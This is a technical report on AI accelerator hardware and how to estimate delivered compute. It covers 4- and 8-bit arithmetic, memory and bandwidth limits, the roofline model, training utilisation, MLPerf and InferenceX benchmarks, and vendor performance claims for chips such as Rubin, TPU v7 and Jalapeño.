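| 8-bit integer multiplier | 282 | 0.2 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplier | 7,700 | 3.7 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | 1,640 | 1.1 |

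Reducing integer precision from 32 bits to 8 makes an adder about four times smaller and a multiplier 12 times smaller, and it cuts the multiplier's energy use by a factor of about 16.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. To multiply two of them, the hardware multiplies the fractions but only adds the exponents. The usual FP8 format has three fraction bits plus an implied leading 1, so a multiplication needs 4 × 4 = 16 single-bit products. FP4 has one fraction bit plus the implied 1, so it needs 2 × 2 = 4. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the core of the multiplier to a quarter, so moving from FP8 to FP4 can yield a gain of more than a factor of two.

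The rest of the circuit shrinks less than the core. In *Jack Unit* (2025), the core takes up 73% of the area of a multiplier for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range and few fraction bits, but only 54% of an FP8 multiplier. If the FP8 multiplier's core shrinks to a quarter of its size and the rest stays the same, the whole multiplier becomes 1.7 times smaller. If the rest also halves, it becomes 2.7 times smaller. The chip must also add up the products at higher precision, and the adder that does this barely shrinks.

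*INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a complete matrix unit using NVIDIA's 4-bit format needs 0.54 times the area and 0.55 times the energy of an 8-bit floating-point unit at the same throughput, a gain of slightly under two times in both compute density and energy efficiency. Integer units would be smaller than their floating-point counterparts, with an 8-bit integer unit needing 0.79 times the area of the 8-bit floating-point unit and a 4-bit integer unit needing 0.38 times. These figures come from a hardware model, not from finished chips.

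Wiring is another reason to expect a factor of two, because the wires that deliver one 8-bit number can deliver two 4-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues fix the throughput ratio in their mixed-format design at two for this reason. Dally also attributes only a doubling to the move from 8 to 4 bits, where the square rule would give a factor of four. The B300 reaches a factor of three on the same process and about the same area as the B200, presumably because NVIDIA reassigned silicon from other formats to 4-bit arithmetic.

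### What four bits cost in accuracy

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent zero and a few magnitudes from 0.5 to 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. A very large number in a block raises the scale factor, so the small numbers in that block are rounded coarsely or to zero.

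Chen and colleagues took an open language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the rounding error on its weights, activations (the values that pass between layers) and gradients (the corrections computed in training). Their signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical error of about 3% for 8-bit floating point and 9% for NVFP4.

They also converted 12 finished models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, directly to several formats and compared the outputs with those of the 16-bit originals. NVFP4 stayed closer to the original than a 4-bit integer format on all 12. The integer format was closer on all 12 when they first applied a Hadamard rotation, which spreads large values across the block and cancels out in the final product. Among 8-bit formats, integers were closer on every model with or without the rotation. So the format that NVIDIA's hardware favours is not always the most accurate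 for its size. The comparison ranks the formats but does not measure how much worse a 4-bit model answers questions. Rare failures also matter to a company that serves a model to millions of people because, as Jouppi points out, one mistake in a billion can make the news.

Low-precision arithmetic is harder to use in training than in serving because rounding errors can build up over trillions of words. At eight bits, these errors have little effect. Chen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), and its final loss (the prediction error that training minimises) was about 0.15% higher than with 16-bit arithmetic. Its average score on six reasoning tests was practically the same.

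The gap is wider at four bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two NVIDIA models on a trillion tokens each: a conventional model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its 30 billion parameters among many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. With the best recipe, the final loss was up to 1.2% above the 16-bit result for the conventional model and up to 0.81% above it for the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than those from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The lower loss didn't clearly improve benchmark scores, where most differences between the recipes were within the noise.

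Those runs kept the last 15% of layers in 16-bit arithmetic. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into four bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short trial can give the wrong ranking. The 16-bit layers also reduce the speedup. On a B200, where 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, leaving 15% of the multiplications in 16 bits cuts the maximum speedup from 4× to about 2.8×.

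*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a partial counterexample, a four-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. Its unusual architecture, which normalises the model's internal values, may have helped. Still, training was only about 20% faster overall than in 16 bits, because much of the work stayed at higher precision. The developers then switched to 16 bits for the rest of the planned six trillion tokens, just as they began to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). In the runs by Agrusa and colleagues, the gap to 16-bit training widened while the learning rate was falling.

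Counting training compute at the 4-bit peak is too optimistic on present evidence. The 8-bit peak is a safer basis, though the evidence for 8-bit training from Chen and colleagues covers only small models.

### Memory and wires improve more slowly

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations of training chips that share the same basic design. The comparison shows how the rest of an accelerator changes as arithmetic becomes more efficient.

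| Per chip | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (tera-FLOP/s) | 46 | 2,307 | 50× |
| HBM capacity (GiB) | 16 | 192 | 12× |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 7,300 | 10× |
| Main on-chip memory (MiB) | 32 | 128 | 4× |
| Links to other TPUs, one direction (GB/s) | 248 | 600 | 2.4× |

To keep TPU v2 busy, a program had to do about 66 operations on each byte it fetched from HBM. On Ironwood it has to do 316, or 632 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the MAC units are more likely to sit waiting for data. (The 50-fold gain is not a gain in density, since the die area grew considerably and Ironwood has two compute dies.)

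On-chip memory lagged because SRAM, the fast memory on the same die as the MAC units, shrinks less than logic from one node to the next. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, summarises an earlier Google paper that quantified the imbalance. From 45 nm to 7 nm, the energy per operation fell 2.6-fold on average, but the energy of an SRAM access fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold, and the energy of sending a signal along a given length of wire fell less than twofold. The energy of an external memory access fell most, by a factor of 6.3, because HBM is packaged right beside the processor.

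Slow wires changed the layout of the chips too. Google's first TPU had one large core, but TPU v2 and v3 have two smaller ones, partly because signals would have taken too long to cross a single large core.

Dally's energy figures show why designers work so hard to keep data close to the MAC units. At 45 nm, reading one 32-bit word from external memory takes 640 picojoules, as much energy as 3,200 8-bit multiplications. Reading it from a small memory next to the MAC unit takes 5 picojoules.

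Designers can respond by giving more of the die to memory, which may lower compute density but still make the chip faster in use. Google's newer inference chip, TPU 8i, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. In simulations from *Coco* (2026), the extra memory helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when answers had to arrive within two seconds. With more experts or looser deadlines, the benefit disappeared.

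Google's chips have also become more energy-efficient. In 16-bit arithmetic, peak performance per rated watt rose about 15-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, or 40% a year. Jouppi and colleagues report a nearly 30-fold rise, but they compare Ironwood's 8-bit rate with TPU v2's 16-bit rate. The 40% annual gain matches Epoch AI's trend for leading hardware. NVIDIA's recent chips have fallen below that trend.

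### Process node against design

If arithmetic often waits for memory, a newer node should speed up real work by much less than it raises density. *Defying Moore*, a study in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, estimates the difference. It sorts a program's running time into three shares, limited by memory bandwidth (*b*), by arithmetic (*c*) and by latency (*l*), meaning delays in operations that keep neither the MAC units nor the memory busy. For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm on a die of about 800 mm², the model amounts to:

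speed-up = 1 ÷ (*b* + *c*/14.5 + *l*/2.6)

The 14.5-fold gain in compute comes from 6.7 times as many MAC units running at about 2.2 times the clock speed. The 2.6-fold gain in latency is the square root of 6.7, one of several values the study tries. The study holds memory bandwidth constant because a designer can attach the same HBM to an old chip as to a new one. For large language models, it attributes 64% of running time to compute, 26% to memory bandwidth and 10% to latency, which gives an overall speed-up of only 2.9 times. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the speed-up is 1.45 times.

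The study calls 2.9 a best case, but that figure depends heavily on the arithmetic share. The 64% comes from a projection for a fast 3 nm chip, whereas the formula needs the share on the old chip. NVIDIA's V100, a 12 nm chip, spent 72% of its time on arithmetic-limited work when running the language model BERT, and 80% when running a speech-recognition model. Putting the V100's shares into the formula gives speed-ups of 3.2 and 4.5. Both are still far below 14.5, so the main conclusion holds.

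The study then tests design separately by simulating Galileo, a specialised accelerator on a 12 nm process, and comparing it with published or measured results for NVIDIA's chips:

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area used in the study (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| 16-bit peak (tera-FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
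| Power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Galileo's speed relative to NVIDIA's chip, inference / training | 2.5× / 2.2× | | 1.4× / 1.1× | |

By these figures the G7 has 1.75 times the A100's compute density, even though its process fits only 40% as many transistors into the same area. It saves space by leaving out the GPU's large register files and 64-bit arithmetic. The two chips have nearly the same peak speed, so most of the G7's speed advantage comes from keeping its MAC units busier. According to the study, the G7 is six to seven times as energy efficient as the A100. This conflicts with Dally's claim, which Merritt quotes, that complex instructions make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators".

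The comparison with the A100 is more convincing than the one with the H100. The study used the slower H100 card, which delivers about 65% of the performance of the version for large servers. Compared with the server version, the G5 would be about 10% slower at inference and 30% slower at training, but would use half the power. It is already slower than the H100 card at training BERT, where the H100 can use 8-bit arithmetic. More importantly, nobody has built the chip. The simulation covers a single accelerator and assumes that 16-bit training needs only a little 32-bit hardware to stay stable. The study also describes software as a significant hurdle for new architectures.

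Even with those doubts, the result is evidence against using a manufacturer's process node to measure how much AI computing it can offer. US export rules avoid this problem for finished chips by testing performance, not just the node. The G7 has a TPP of about 5,200 and a performance density of about 10, so it would fall into the strictest category despite its old process.

In its table of process nodes, the study estimates that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm raises transistor density by nearly 60% but lowers the cost per transistor by only 4% and doesn't reduce power. This matters for forecasts because the density gain would add little computing power where money or electricity is the limiting factor.

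## How much of the specified performance chips deliver in use

Chips with similar peak dense throughput can do very different amounts of useful work because their MAC units often have to wait for data. A forecast that estimates compute from silicon or electricity supply and peak dense throughput needs to correct for this by an amount that depends on the workload.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate the best speed a chip can reach on a given task:

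**achievable FLOP/s = the lesser of dense peak and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched)**

Achievable speed, plotted against FLOP per byte, rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat.

An H100 that applies a 4,096 × 4,096 table of 16-bit weights to a single token does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Each weight is two bytes long, so the chip does one operation per byte of weights it reads. Its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, which limits it to 3.35 tera-FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its 989 tera-FLOP/s peak. If it applies the same weights to 100 tokens at once, it does 100 operations per byte and can reach 335 tera-FLOP/s. Above about 295 tokens, or 345 if the bytes for inputs and results are included, the chip is limited by its arithmetic speed instead of its memory bandwidth.

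Below that point, a version of the H100 with twice the compute density would be no faster. Memory bandwidth would be the scarce input.

Training is on the flat part of the roof because a run processes huge batches of tokens, so each weight the chip fetches is used for many of them. Reading a prompt (prefill) is similar, since all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. But when generating an answer (decode), the chip has to read the weights again for every token, because each token depends on the one before. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, decode at small batch sizes does only one or two operations per byte.

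An operator can get more of a chip's specified performance by generating tokens for many users at once, because each read of the model's weights then serves all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing earlier text. The chip has to read each cache separately, so serving more users spreads only the weight traffic among them.

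Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For 100 users, the formulas give these times:

| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens each | 100 ms | 1 ms |
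| Generating 1,000 tokens each | 30 ms | 918 ms |

While the rack generates text, its MAC units are busy about 3% of the time. Operators can use some of this idle time by processing one group's prompts while generating another group's answers. Epoch AI calculates that, with this overlap, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 869 users per rack. Its combined formula uses a higher figure for decode arithmetic than the step before it, and the lower figure would put the limit nearer 1,090 users. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users, because the arithmetic for relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length.

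Real systems perform below the roofline. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and that each step took a further 5 milliseconds. The correction reduced the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The 30% also includes the effect of time chips spend sending data to each other, so it doesn't measure memory bandwidth alone.

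Memory capacity can also limit delivered performance. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) compares workloads by their arithmetic per byte of memory capacity as well as per byte of bandwidth. It applies this comparison to AI agents, whose long sessions can fill the memory with caches before there are enough users to keep either the MAC units or the memory channels busy.

### Utilisation in large training runs

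Well-optimised training runs achieve about 35% to 50% of the chips' specified performance, and poorly optimised ones can fall to 10% or 20%. These figures usually include only the arithmetic the model needs.

Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. That is roughly 380 to 430 tera-FLOP/s per chip, out of a specified 989. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and fell to 41% on 16,384, because Meta kept the total batch the same and each group of chips had less to do between exchanges of data. It was 38% in the phase with very long sequences, which needed more communication between chips.

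Later that year the Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail about its V3 model to calculate a comparable figure. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic rate in these formats but slower links between chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, each chip averaged about 340 tera-FLOP/s. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in eight bits. A forecaster who applies Llama's "about 40%" to an 8-bit or 4-bit peak will therefore overestimate how much training computation the chips will deliver.

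Several things lower utilisation besides slow memory. Chips that hold successive layers of a model wait for each other at the start and end of every batch. Chips that hold parts of the same layer have to exchange results before they can continue. Some operations, such as normalising values between layers, barely use the MAC units. Crashes and restarts also waste time, which is often left out of the published percentages.

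### MLPerf

The MLPerf benchmarks are the most established tests of different chips on the same work. MLCommons (2026), an industry body with more than 125 members, organises them. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, so a chip gets no credit for fast arithmetic that makes the model worse.

The latest round, v6.1, came out in November 2026 and was the first to include Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300, the previous generation, on all seven tests:

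| Test | Chips | Rubin's speed per chip relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B (language model) | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language model) | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 (image generator) | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 (recommender) | 128 | 1.4× |

Rubin's dense peak is 1.6 times the GB300's in 16-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times in 8-bit and 2.3 times in 4-bit. If both chips did all their work in four bits, these results would put Rubin's utilisation 14% to 40% below the GB300's. More likely, the runs mixed formats, as the 4-bit training recipes do, and the 16-bit parts limited Rubin's speedup. Rubin's software is also newer, and NVIDIA has already shortened three of the training times in reruns that MLCommons has not verified.

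Communication between chips slowed training only slightly at this scale. On DeepSeek-V3, increasing the number of Rubin chips from 256 to 1,024 cut the training time from about 16 minutes to 4.14 minutes, 97% of a perfect fourfold speedup.

MLPerf is less useful for comparing companies. Only NVIDIA had results on every test, and 80% of the submissions in the main division ran on its hardware. Google (2026) published ten results, but they cover both its own Ironwood TPUs (TPU v7) and NVIDIA GPUs that it rents out.

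MLPerf Inference rankings also depend on system size. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD took first place on the DeepSeek R1 model in the September 2026 round with 512 of its MI355X chips. NVIDIA's largest GB300 and GB200 systems had 288, so the ranking doesn't show whose chip is faster. In the same round, 72 Rubin chips were 95% faster than the GB300, and software alone made some NVIDIA systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round.

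### InferenceX and AgentX

MLPerf rounds are months apart, while serving software changes weekly, so SemiAnalysis runs its own open-source benchmark, InferenceX, continuously. Operators can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so InferenceX reports a curve for each chip rather than a single score. The curve plots tokens per second for each user against total output per chip or per dollar. The ratio between two chips therefore holds only at a given speed per user. According to SemiWiki's summary of the February 2026 edition, Blackwell racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, the H100's generation, depending on that speed.

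The original tests used requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which run to a million tokens and include tool calls and bursts of sub-agents. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, but more than 95% of it is already in the cache. For a 128,000-token history, that leaves fewer than 6,400 tokens to process. The benchmark therefore requires much less arithmetic than its prompt lengths suggest, but the system has to store and move much more cached data.

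SemiAnalysis runs the full set on more than 1,000 chips, which draw about two megawatts. It checks accuracy at every point and mostly uses the publicly recommended software settings instead of ones tuned for the test. At launch, the chips included NVIDIA's H200, B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, and three from AMD.

Google's TPU v7 joined in autumn. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report results on AgentX for four models:

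| Model | Format on TPU v7 | TPU v7's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and MI355X in 8-bit; behind NVIDIA's chips in 4-bit |
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of GB300 in 8-bit at every speed; level with GB300 in 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | Close to GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Close to NVIDIA's chips |

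After Google's Qwen3.5 result, NVIDIA submitted a new 4-bit run on the GB300. According to Shan and colleagues, the TPU still produced 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300 over most of the curve.

Much of the 2.7-fold lead probably comes from price and software, because the chips have similar specifications. In 8-bit arithmetic a TPU v7 has a peak of about 4,600 tera-FLOP/s, against 4,500 for a B200 and 5,000 for a B300, and its memory is slightly slower than theirs. The prices are those for outside customers, so they matter to a forecast in which money is the scarce input, but they don't show how much computing Google gets from a wafer or a megawatt. The GLM-5.2 results also depend heavily on whether a customer accepts NVIDIA's faster four-bit format, to which Shan and colleagues attribute some loss of quality.

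Amazon's Trainium3 followed in late November. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that it delivered more performance per dollar than every other chip except Rubin, at every speed they tested. They credit both Amazon's low costs and the chip's design. In their measurements, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when fetching small pieces of data, which NVIDIA's GPUs could not do.

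Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power. Forkast reports that a GB300 rack can serve 91,507 agents per megawatt when each gets 20 tokens per second, about 20 times as many as the H200. The GB300's best peak performance per rated watt is only about four times the H200's. An eight-chip MI355X server served 3,551 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis set it up without AMD's help, so AMD could probably improve the result.

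### NVIDIA's figures for Rubin

In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that Rubin racks delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks. In November it reported a gain of more than ten times on a different benchmark. The hardware improved much less than that:

| Rubin relative to GB300 | Per chip | Per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 4-bit peak | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.75× | 2.1× |
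| Memory capacity | 1× | 0.8× |
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | 1.4× to 2× | 1.1× to 1.6× |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, 72 Rubin chips | 1.95× | 1.5× |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | 28× | 11× |
| NVIDIA's own AgentX run, DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | up to 30× |

The per-watt figures in the first five rows are based on chip power, using the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA assumed for Rubin and 1,400 for the GB300. They are also based on the assumption that the GB300 system in the inference test had 72 chips.

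The tenfold figure comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark for agents and other live services. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes both runs. The Rubin result was still provisional.

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous queries | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
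| Wait for first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

NVIDIA required both systems to give users at least 50 tokens per second. At that standard, the GB300 system handled one query per chip, while the Rubin system handled 32. The GB300 was therefore running close to its fastest response speed on this model, where it is least efficient. The match in "response speed" covers only the rate at which tokens arrive, and Rubin's slowest tenth of users waited at least twice as long for the first token.

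A speed requirement can turn a modest hardware gain into a much larger gain in the number of users served. In an invented example, a service must generate 50 tokens per second for each user, which allows 20 milliseconds per token. An old system takes 18 milliseconds to read the model's weights, leaving two to read users' caches. A new system with memory 2.75 times as fast reads the weights in 6.5 milliseconds, leaving 13.5, and also reads each cache 2.75 times as fast. It can therefore serve about 18 times as many users, provided their caches fit in memory. If the service had to generate only five tokens per second, the new system could serve just 2.9 times as many users as the old one. A gain of ten or thirty times therefore doesn't require a hidden improvement in the chips.

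The thirtyfold figure depends even more on the choice of workload. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, describes it as the largest gap on the curve. It comes from NVIDIA's own run of the AgentX sessions, and SemiAnalysis's review is still pending. The same post puts the GB300 at up to 15 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Multiplying the two figures to get a 450-fold gain over two generations could overstate the improvement, because each is a maximum and they may occur at different speeds.

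Software's contribution to performance is hard to separate from the hardware's. One important method is multi-token prediction, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them all in one pass, so that each reading of the weights can yield several tokens. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this method cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens per second per user, a 21-fold reduction on the same hardware. If only one side of a comparison uses such a method, the ratio is a poor measure of the difference between the chips. Koparkar lists other methods, including using separate groups of chips for prefill and decode and moving inactive caches to cheaper storage. Many of these also work on the GB300, so Rubin's lead could shrink as the GB300's software improves.

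Rack design matters more in older comparisons, such as Blackwell racks against Hopper servers. A mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks can be spread over all 72 chips in a Blackwell rack, so each chip reads fewer weights. According to SemiWiki, the racks' advantage comes from the very fast links between these chips, and it shrinks at the highest speeds per user, where the work stays within eight chips. The GB300 already comes in 72-chip racks, so Rubin's only advantage here is faster links between the chips.

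Going by the MLPerf results and rated power, a company that trains models on a fixed number of megawatts would gain perhaps 10% to 60% by replacing GB300s with Rubins, while one that sells fast responses from very large models could gain tenfold on that part of its business. Neither ten nor thirty is therefore a safe multiplier for a forecast in which electricity is the scarce input.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

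The same questions apply to Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom for inference only, and presented results from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX suite in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of GB200 and GB300 racks on three open models, and 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency.

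The per-kilowatt figures use each chip's rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt was 1.5 to 1.9 times the GB300's, so at half the power, each Jalapeño produced about 75% to 95% as many tokens as a GB300. On these numbers, an operator short of electricity would prefer Jalapeño, while one short of packages or server slots might prefer the GB300. Comparing how well the two chips use silicon would also require their die areas.

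Calculations based on rated power may understate Jalapeño's efficiency, since OpenAI measured sustained draws of 550 watts or less. OpenAI also compared the chips by total power, including each chip's share of the rest of the system, which came to 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 2.55 for the GB300. Tom's Hardware reports that this comparison narrows the gap. The power figures alone would widen it slightly, because the GB300 has 2.16 times Jalapeño's total power but only twice its rated power. The appendix with these figures therefore presumably compares different runs as well.

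The choice of baseline has a larger effect. OpenAI's main comparisons did not use multi-token prediction. Against a GB300 that did, Jalapeño's best lead fell to about 1.5 times. But at the GB300's fastest settings, OpenAI claims leads of 8.6 to 104.3 times, for the same reason that NVIDIA can claim 30 times. OpenAI didn't test Jalapeño against Rubin, the chip it will compete with in OpenAI's own data centres.

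### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

If dense peak is a poor guide to inference, adding up the peaks of all the world's chips is a poor guide to how much inference they can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. It combines the three because, following the roofline model, generating a token takes time for arithmetic, for fetching weights and caches, and for passing results between the chips that hold different parts of the model. Doubling a chip's FLOP/s shortens only the arithmetic, and does not speed up generation if the chip was already waiting for memory. Epoch AI's earlier model, from May 2026, treated arithmetic and memory explicitly but left communication inside its fitted correction factors.

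In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore grew about 1.8-fold over the year.

Faster memory probably explains only part of that. In May Epoch AI estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and total computing power 3.4-fold, so bandwidth relative to computing power was growing about 1.2-fold a year. Between the H100 and the GB300, bandwidth and peak 8-bit performance both rose about 2.5-fold, but memory capacity rose 3.6-fold and the usual number of closely linked chips rose from eight to 72. Larger memories and larger groups of linked chips are therefore likely causes of the rest.

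The 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity depends on the workload. In Epoch AI's May estimate, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, so a different mix of requests could change an index of this kind considerably. In that earlier model, inference capacity also grew 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts, no faster than computing power. For agents, a forecast that tracks only 8-bit computing power would have missed over 40% of the capacity available at the end of the year. For training, the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power is the better guide, but even that may be too high, because Rubin's training speed has so far risen less than its 8-bit peak.

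## Density claims for new kinds of accelerator

Researchers and start-ups are building accelerators that differ from GPUs and TPUs in where they store a model's weights or how they multiply. Some publish compute densities hundreds or thousands of times the H100's. Most of those figures cover only the part that multiplies. A working accelerator also needs memory and control circuits, and one that computes with light or analogue currents needs converters between those signals and digital numbers.

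### Energy in the logic and in the system

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that a digital multiply-accumulate (MAC) uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the logic alone, but that an operation uses 10 to 100 picojoules across a whole GPU or TPU system. Moving data can use hundreds of picojoules per number, and cooling, power conversion and idle equipment multiply the total by a further factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They argue that better transistors alone can't close this gap, because one digital MAC takes thousands of switching events. They favour analogue circuits that need only a handful of charge transfers.

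The system range is far above the energy per operation that specification sheets imply for low-precision arithmetic. At rated power and dense peak, an H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation and a B200 uses 0.11 per 4-bit operation, including memory and control. The range does fit the H100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at about 10 picojoules per operation, and chips that spend most of their time waiting for data. For example, when an H100 generates text for ten users at once, memory limits it to about 34 tera-FLOP/s, so each operation would use 21 picojoules at 700 watts.

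A new design that avoids moving the weights therefore has a much easier target than one that only reduces the energy used for multiplication, at least when it serves few users. It has to beat tens of picojoules rather than a few tenths of a picojoule.

### Weights in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras use ordinary digital MAC units but keep the weights in on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. A recent Groq chip reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times Rubin's HBM bandwidth, so it can generate text for a single user much faster.

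Groq's engineers reported in 2020 that their first chip performed more than one tera-operation per second per mm² at 8-bit precision. That is at least 0.5 tera-MAC/s per mm², compared with 0.38 for the A100 with 8-bit integers and 1.22 for the H100.

Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and connects neighbouring dies with wires across the gaps normally left for the saw, a method called field stitching. Its third-generation chip covers 46,225 mm², 57 times the area of an H100 die. Cerebras quotes a 16-bit peak of 125 peta-FLOP/s, which would be 1.35 tera-MAC/s per mm², but that peak appears to include sparsity. With 900,000 cores, eight MACs per core per cycle and a clock of roughly 1.1 GHz, the dense figure would be about 0.17 tera-MAC/s per mm², slightly below the A100's. The complete system draws roughly 23 kilowatts, so its dense efficiency would be about 0.7 tera-FLOP per joule, half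 the H100's figure, which counts only the chip's power.

The real benefit of a whole wafer is faster communication. Each die edge in Tesla's Dojo, another wafer-scale design, carries 2 terabytes per second, while an H100's links carry 0.9, according to Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Wafer-scale Computing*. They modelled the training of GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s and found that raising the links' bandwidth to 2 terabytes per second would cut training time by 37%. But designers have to power and cool a very large piece of silicon and work around its defects.

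Memory capacity is the main weakness of both the Cerebras and Groq designs. Epoch AI's example model, Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in the HBM of two GB300s. It would need 12 Cerebras wafers, at 44 gigabytes each, or about 2,200 of Groq's first chips, at 230 megabytes each.

Even so, this family of accelerators has made the most commercial progress. Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now serves OpenAI's models and that NVIDIA absorbed Groq's chip team in a $20 billion deal.

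### Computing inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell multiplies the voltage by the weight, because the resulting current equals voltage times conductance. The currents from all the cells on a wire add together, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) explain in *When In-memory Computing Meets Spiking Neural Networks* that the weights never move, so the chip avoids most of the memory traffic that slows a GPU. Digital in-memory chips use small logic circuits next to the memory cells, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

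In *MEGATRON*, Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) built and measured an analogue chip on a 28 nm process. Its array of phase-change memory multiplies 512 × 512 matrices, with 8-bit inputs and weights accurate to about four bits. They report 57.5 tera-operations per joule when many inputs share the same weights, and 18.9 for one input at a time. For comparison, Rubin's 8-bit peak works out at 9.7 tera-operations per joule.

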